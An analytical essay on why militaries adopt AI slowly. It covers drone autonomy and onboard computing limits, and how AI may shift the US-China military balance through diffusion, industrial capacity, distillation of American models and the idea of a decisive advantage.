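Steckler divides the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of the use of force. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His main case is autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest applications.

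Steckler's most detailed example is the Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache helicopters. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that experimented freely with these pairings raised its mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to one of its commanders. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this success with the Shadow, an older drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Commanders used it as an additional sensor for the helicopter and didn't change how they fought. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the programme continued until 2025, and Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme.

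The Army's mistake resembles that of factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. Replicator had the same problem because it supplied drones without new doctrine for using them. It also had no budget of its own, so the services made it use their existing contracts. Trust can be a problem even for software. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

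These examples show that the US armed forces adopt technology slowly, but they are weaker evidence that general-purpose technologies take especially long to adopt. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, under an urgent contract in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. An uncrewed helicopter is a narrow technology by Ding and Dafoe's criteria, so its delay must have other causes. Steckler's work is not an independent check on the theory, since he builds on Ding's work and belongs to GovAI, the research group Dafoe founded.

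Software is easier to produce than drones and cheaper to test, but it still needs reliable models, usable data and people who trust it. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic resistance to fade quickly in a major war, and military culture to then change once commanders see the consequences of not adapting. Some industrial limits would remain because American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries, rare earths and basic chips, which they couldn't replace through urgency alone.

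Computing power also limits what drones can do. An enemy can jam the connection to a distant data centre, so a drone may have to run its AI on board, where weight and electricity are limited. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) found that the same small language model ran 12 to 17 times slower on a drone's computer than on a Mac. Three of the four specialised decision models in the study never produced an answer on the drone's computer.

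GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. Even then, the models would have to react fast enough and cope with combat conditions, so GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots. Large, expensive aircraft will probably get sophisticated autonomy before small, cheap ones. Still, one to three years is short enough that if adoption takes until the 2050s, onboard computing is unlikely to be the main reason.

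### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can do some of the work that its own adoption requires, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory or teach anyone to wire it. Maven already includes tools that help people with little programming experience build their own applications. The Pentagon is also trying out AI to draft contracts and speed up the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. Getting from a first call for proposals to that approval can currently take 18 months.

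There is little evidence yet of how much time this saves. The Pentagon has cut the time it takes to select suppliers from months to days, but Defense One attributes the change to more flexible contracts and an online marketplace, not AI.

AI can improve quickly in a single application, such as hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. A model had first beaten the institute's smaller and weakly defended test network only in April. The harder network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the models would perform against a real opponent. But a military cyber unit could use such a model without building a new aircraft or spending years training more hackers, two of the usual sources of delay.

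The main reply is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that people and institutions change at their own pace however fast the technology improves, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Military experience in 2026 partly supports this. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon requires its offices to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, but its capacity to evaluate them has not kept up, and it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They add that rushing can backfire because operators avoid systems whose failures nobody has studied.

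The Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, so it wants secure ones of its own. Stanley testified that new infrastructure usually takes three to five years, though the Pentagon hopes to shorten this by using capacity that companies already have.

How much AI shortens the lag depends on how soon it can do most skilled work, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

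Even Erdil's slower forecast is hard to reconcile with a timetable based on electricity. If AI can do nearly all human work by 2040, it can do most of the engineering and retraining at least ten years before the 2050s. The remaining delay would come mostly from building factories and data centres and from commanders' reluctance to hand over decisions.

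## The United States, China and the balance of power

Ding and Dafoe predict that AI could reinforce existing military balances, contrary to a common expectation, called levelling, that AI will narrow the gaps between armed forces.

### Why AI might narrow military gaps

Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI could make military power more equal between countries. Technologies with only military uses, such as stealth, tend to spread slowly because they are expensive and hard to copy. Commercial technologies tend to spread faster because companies sell them abroad and foreign competitors imitate them. Railways were very useful for moving armies in the nineteenth century, but businesses also wanted to ship goods quickly, so many countries built dense networks and no army could keep an advantage in them for long. If military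 AI is closely related to commercial AI, the gap between the United States and China could narrow in the same way, as could the gaps between other countries.

Horowitz cautioned that this might not happen. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and if only the richest companies and countries can afford it, AI will make powerful countries stronger. (Running a model takes much less, so a country that obtains a trained model avoids most of the cost.) He also thought that some of the most important military uses, such as coordinating a whole battle, might have no civilian counterpart for militaries to copy. AI would then shift power mainly among leading armed forces such as those of the United States, China and Russia.

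Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, expected general-purpose technologies to level the balance of power more than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes. Governments dominate prestige technologies, which have high fixed costs, whereas private companies dominate general-purpose technologies, which have lower ones. Private companies also dominate the most advanced AI, but its fixed costs are now high. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, puts the computing cost of training a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

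Ding and Dafoe answer that acquiring one application isn't the same as adopting the technology, and that adoption can differ widely even between advanced economies. They give the example of Japan, which was a leading producer of electronics. Between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers, the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

Horowitz doesn't think access is enough either. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won because it combined them better. He disagrees with Ding and Dafoe mostly about what holds back armed forces that already have access. He emphasises organisation, while they emphasise the industrial base. If Horowitz is right, a country with a weaker AI industry could overtake a stronger one by reorganising its forces sooner.

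### Skills and computing power

Ding extended the argument to whole economies in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most successfully across its industries, even if another country invented it. Germany had the leading chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. According to Ding, spreading a technology this way depends most on an education system that trains many competent engineers.

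The book concludes that the United States is better placed than China to develop the skills that AI requires. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but lags in software engineering education and in how much its businesses use information technology. Ding and Dafoe argue similarly that armed forces need access to many ordinary AI engineers more than to a few stars.

In an *Asia Policy* roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner found the book's history persuasive but doubted its use to governments. He argued that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that adoption is so slow that a shift in power begins decades before it becomes visible. Ding replied that patents give some early signs and that leaders can at least avoid harming their own countries, for instance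 by not turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. The objection about the lag also applies to the military theory, because if the largest gains arrive in the 2050s, it is hard for an army to know in the 2020s whether it is ahead.

The United States also has an advantage in computing power, and since 2022 it has restricted exports of high-end chips to China. But armed forces need more than data centres to use AI, and American drone makers depend on Chinese parts. So industrial dependency probably favours the United States if AI changes war mainly through software, but could favour China if it does so mainly through huge numbers of drones. Ding and Dafoe don't explain how to weigh computing power against drone manufacturing when assessing an industrial base.

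### Links between armed forces and AI companies

Ding and Dafoe suggest that the Chinese military has weak links to civilian industry. Their only evidence is a note on information technology that cites a 2013 book. After the book was published, Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion", the closer integration of defence and civilian industry, a national strategy.

More recent evidence suggests that "weak" is now an overstatement. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes won many of them. But about three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies with no reported state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. The data come from published notices, so they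 exclude secret contracts, and they don't cover whether the products worked or units used them.

Even so, links between the defence and commercial industries may be considerably stronger in the United States. In the working paper *The Best of Both Worlds?*, Ding measures how far the two share research, technology, facilities and investment. He finds that China lags well behind, although many American officials believe the opposite. Chinese assessments also describe a vast gap. Ding's finding is compatible with CSET's, since a military can buy from many private companies and still share little with them. However, Ding is testing a claim that his own theory depends on, so a similar result from someone else would be more convincing.

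The American military's links with AI companies are close but not secure. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. The campaign against Iran began a day later, and Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in it despite the order.

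The dispute shows how much the Pentagon had come to rely on one company. It also shows the value of a broad industry, because OpenAI and other American companies make comparable models and were willing to supply them. The US Army adapted to civilian industry when it accepted alternating current, but here the government tried to make the company adapt. If such disputes drove AI companies away from defence work, the United States could have the better AI industry and still gain less military benefit from it.

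The release of new models is another source of conflict. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside AI companies to watch for breakthroughs and arrange a period of exclusive military access before the public release. This would bring the Pentagon closer to the companies, but the companies would lose sales while they waited. Ding and Dafoe's theory suggests that the wait would also delay complementary innovations, because civilian users produce most of them and can't start on a model they don't have. A head start of a few months is also of little use to an office that needs 18 months to get software approved.

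Industrial dependency could favour either the United States or China. If Chinese companies kept winning military contracts while American ones fell out with their government, the theory would predict that China would gain.

### Copying American models

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), provides the best-documented case of AI spreading to a rival military. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including over 60 that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed. The documents describe wide use of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one, in some cases an American one.

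Researchers from a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing wanted help with sensitive source code but couldn't trust a foreign model with classified material. One of their papers, published in 2025, describes how they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media, although Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

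These examples are good evidence of access but weak evidence of adoption, because they are research projects and nothing in the story shows that units use the results. GPT-3.5 was also about three years old when the paper using it came out. Two other projects sound more military, since they put image-recognition models on drones and other tactical hardware, but AsiaOne doesn't say that the original models were American. Engineers commonly use distillation to shrink their own models, so those two projects may not involve copying a foreign model.

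Distillation probably helps China keep up in the models themselves. Elbaum blames it for much of the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. Chinese developers dispute this explanation. The start-up Moonshot, for instance, denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

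Elbaum understates the cost of copying, though, by leaving out the good model that cheap copying usually has to start from. He writes that Stanford researchers distilled Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train, into a similar model for $600. The researchers actually started with Llama itself and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, provide that starting point free of charge. An armed force can also run them on its own computers, which solves the problem of secrecy. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences had used an early version of Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Almost any country can now obtain capable AI through open-weight models, but it still needs people who can connect a model to its own data, test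 it and train others to use it.

Cheap precision weapons are a better argument that AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because they are already used on a large scale. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI could make the quantity of weapons matter more again, after decades in which armed forces bought fewer and better ones. He has since described an era of "precise mass", in which commercial electronics and AI let much weaker forces field large numbers of accurate drones and missiles. Ukraine's $300 guidance modules are an example.

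Ding and Dafoe could reply that drones are only one application, and that Ukraine had a large civilian software industry whose engineers worked closely with the army. That is fair, but if one application can do so much to offset a stronger opponent, a country may not need the full transformation to narrow the military gap that matters to it.

### Could one country gain a decisive advantage?

Some writers expect AI to have much more sudden effects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the first country to build AI far more capable than humans could dominate all others. They think rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and want governments to use the threat of sabotage to deter one another, much as nuclear powers do. Mitre and Predd (2025), in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, consider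 whether advanced AI could produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. They present this as a risk to prepare for rather than as a prediction.

Horowitz argued in 2018 that being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle a broad range of problems as people do) would matter only if the leader could secure its position before others caught up. He thought a lead that large was unlikely.

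The two views differ partly over how much else has to change before a better model increases military power. A decisive advantage is most plausible in hacking, because a cyber unit can use a new model with little new equipment. A better submarine or missile defence still needs factories, crews and years of testing, even if AI designs it. A rival with nuclear weapons could also retaliate, so a decisive advantage would probably have to include a way to stop those weapons, many of which are on submarines.

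They also differ over whether AI can replace the people on whom diffusion depends. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own diffusion. Ding doesn't address this question in his response, though it is probably the most important one for the theory. If AI systems can do the work of engineers, a country no longer needs a large supply of engineers. Industrial dependency could still hold, but the relevant industrial base would be mainly data centres, power stations and factories.

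A lead also won't last long enough to be decisive if rivals can reproduce each new model within months. But distillation works only if rivals can obtain the model's outputs. If a company or government kept its best model secret and used it to build better ones, rivals would find it much harder to keep up without espionage. The record of copying public models is therefore only weak evidence against a decisive advantage.

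### A sprint or a long race

The policy implications here are inferences from the two views and don't come from Ding and Dafoe. If the first country to build very advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, arriving six months late could be disastrous. Governments would then have strong reasons to spend heavily on the leading models, cut short safety testing and consider sabotaging their rivals.

If the outcome depends on diffusion, a six-month lead in models matters much less. Governments would do better to train engineers, organise their data and reform how they buy software. They could also agree to slow the development of the most advanced models while giving up less military advantage, since their forces would still have years of work to do with existing models.

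Horowitz, however, expected pressure to race whether AI spreads between countries quickly or slowly. If it spreads slowly, each country fears that a rival will gain a lead it can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, each has to hurry to keep up. AI progress is also harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments tend to assume the worst about their rivals.

Rivalry could also shorten the adoption lag. Using two centuries of data, *Technological change and the international system* finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, because leaders worry more about attack or coercion. If that holds for AI, China's rise could speed up military adoption in both countries. Some of that speed would probably come from skipping tests. The Pentagon's rule that offices adopt new models within 30 days already creates this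 risk.

Some policies that make sense in a sprint would do harm in a long race. A government that expects a sprint has reason to keep its best models secret and to exclude foreign researchers who might pass on what they learn. If it expects a long race, it wants companies to release models widely so that civilian users find new applications, and it wants to attract as many foreign engineers as it can.
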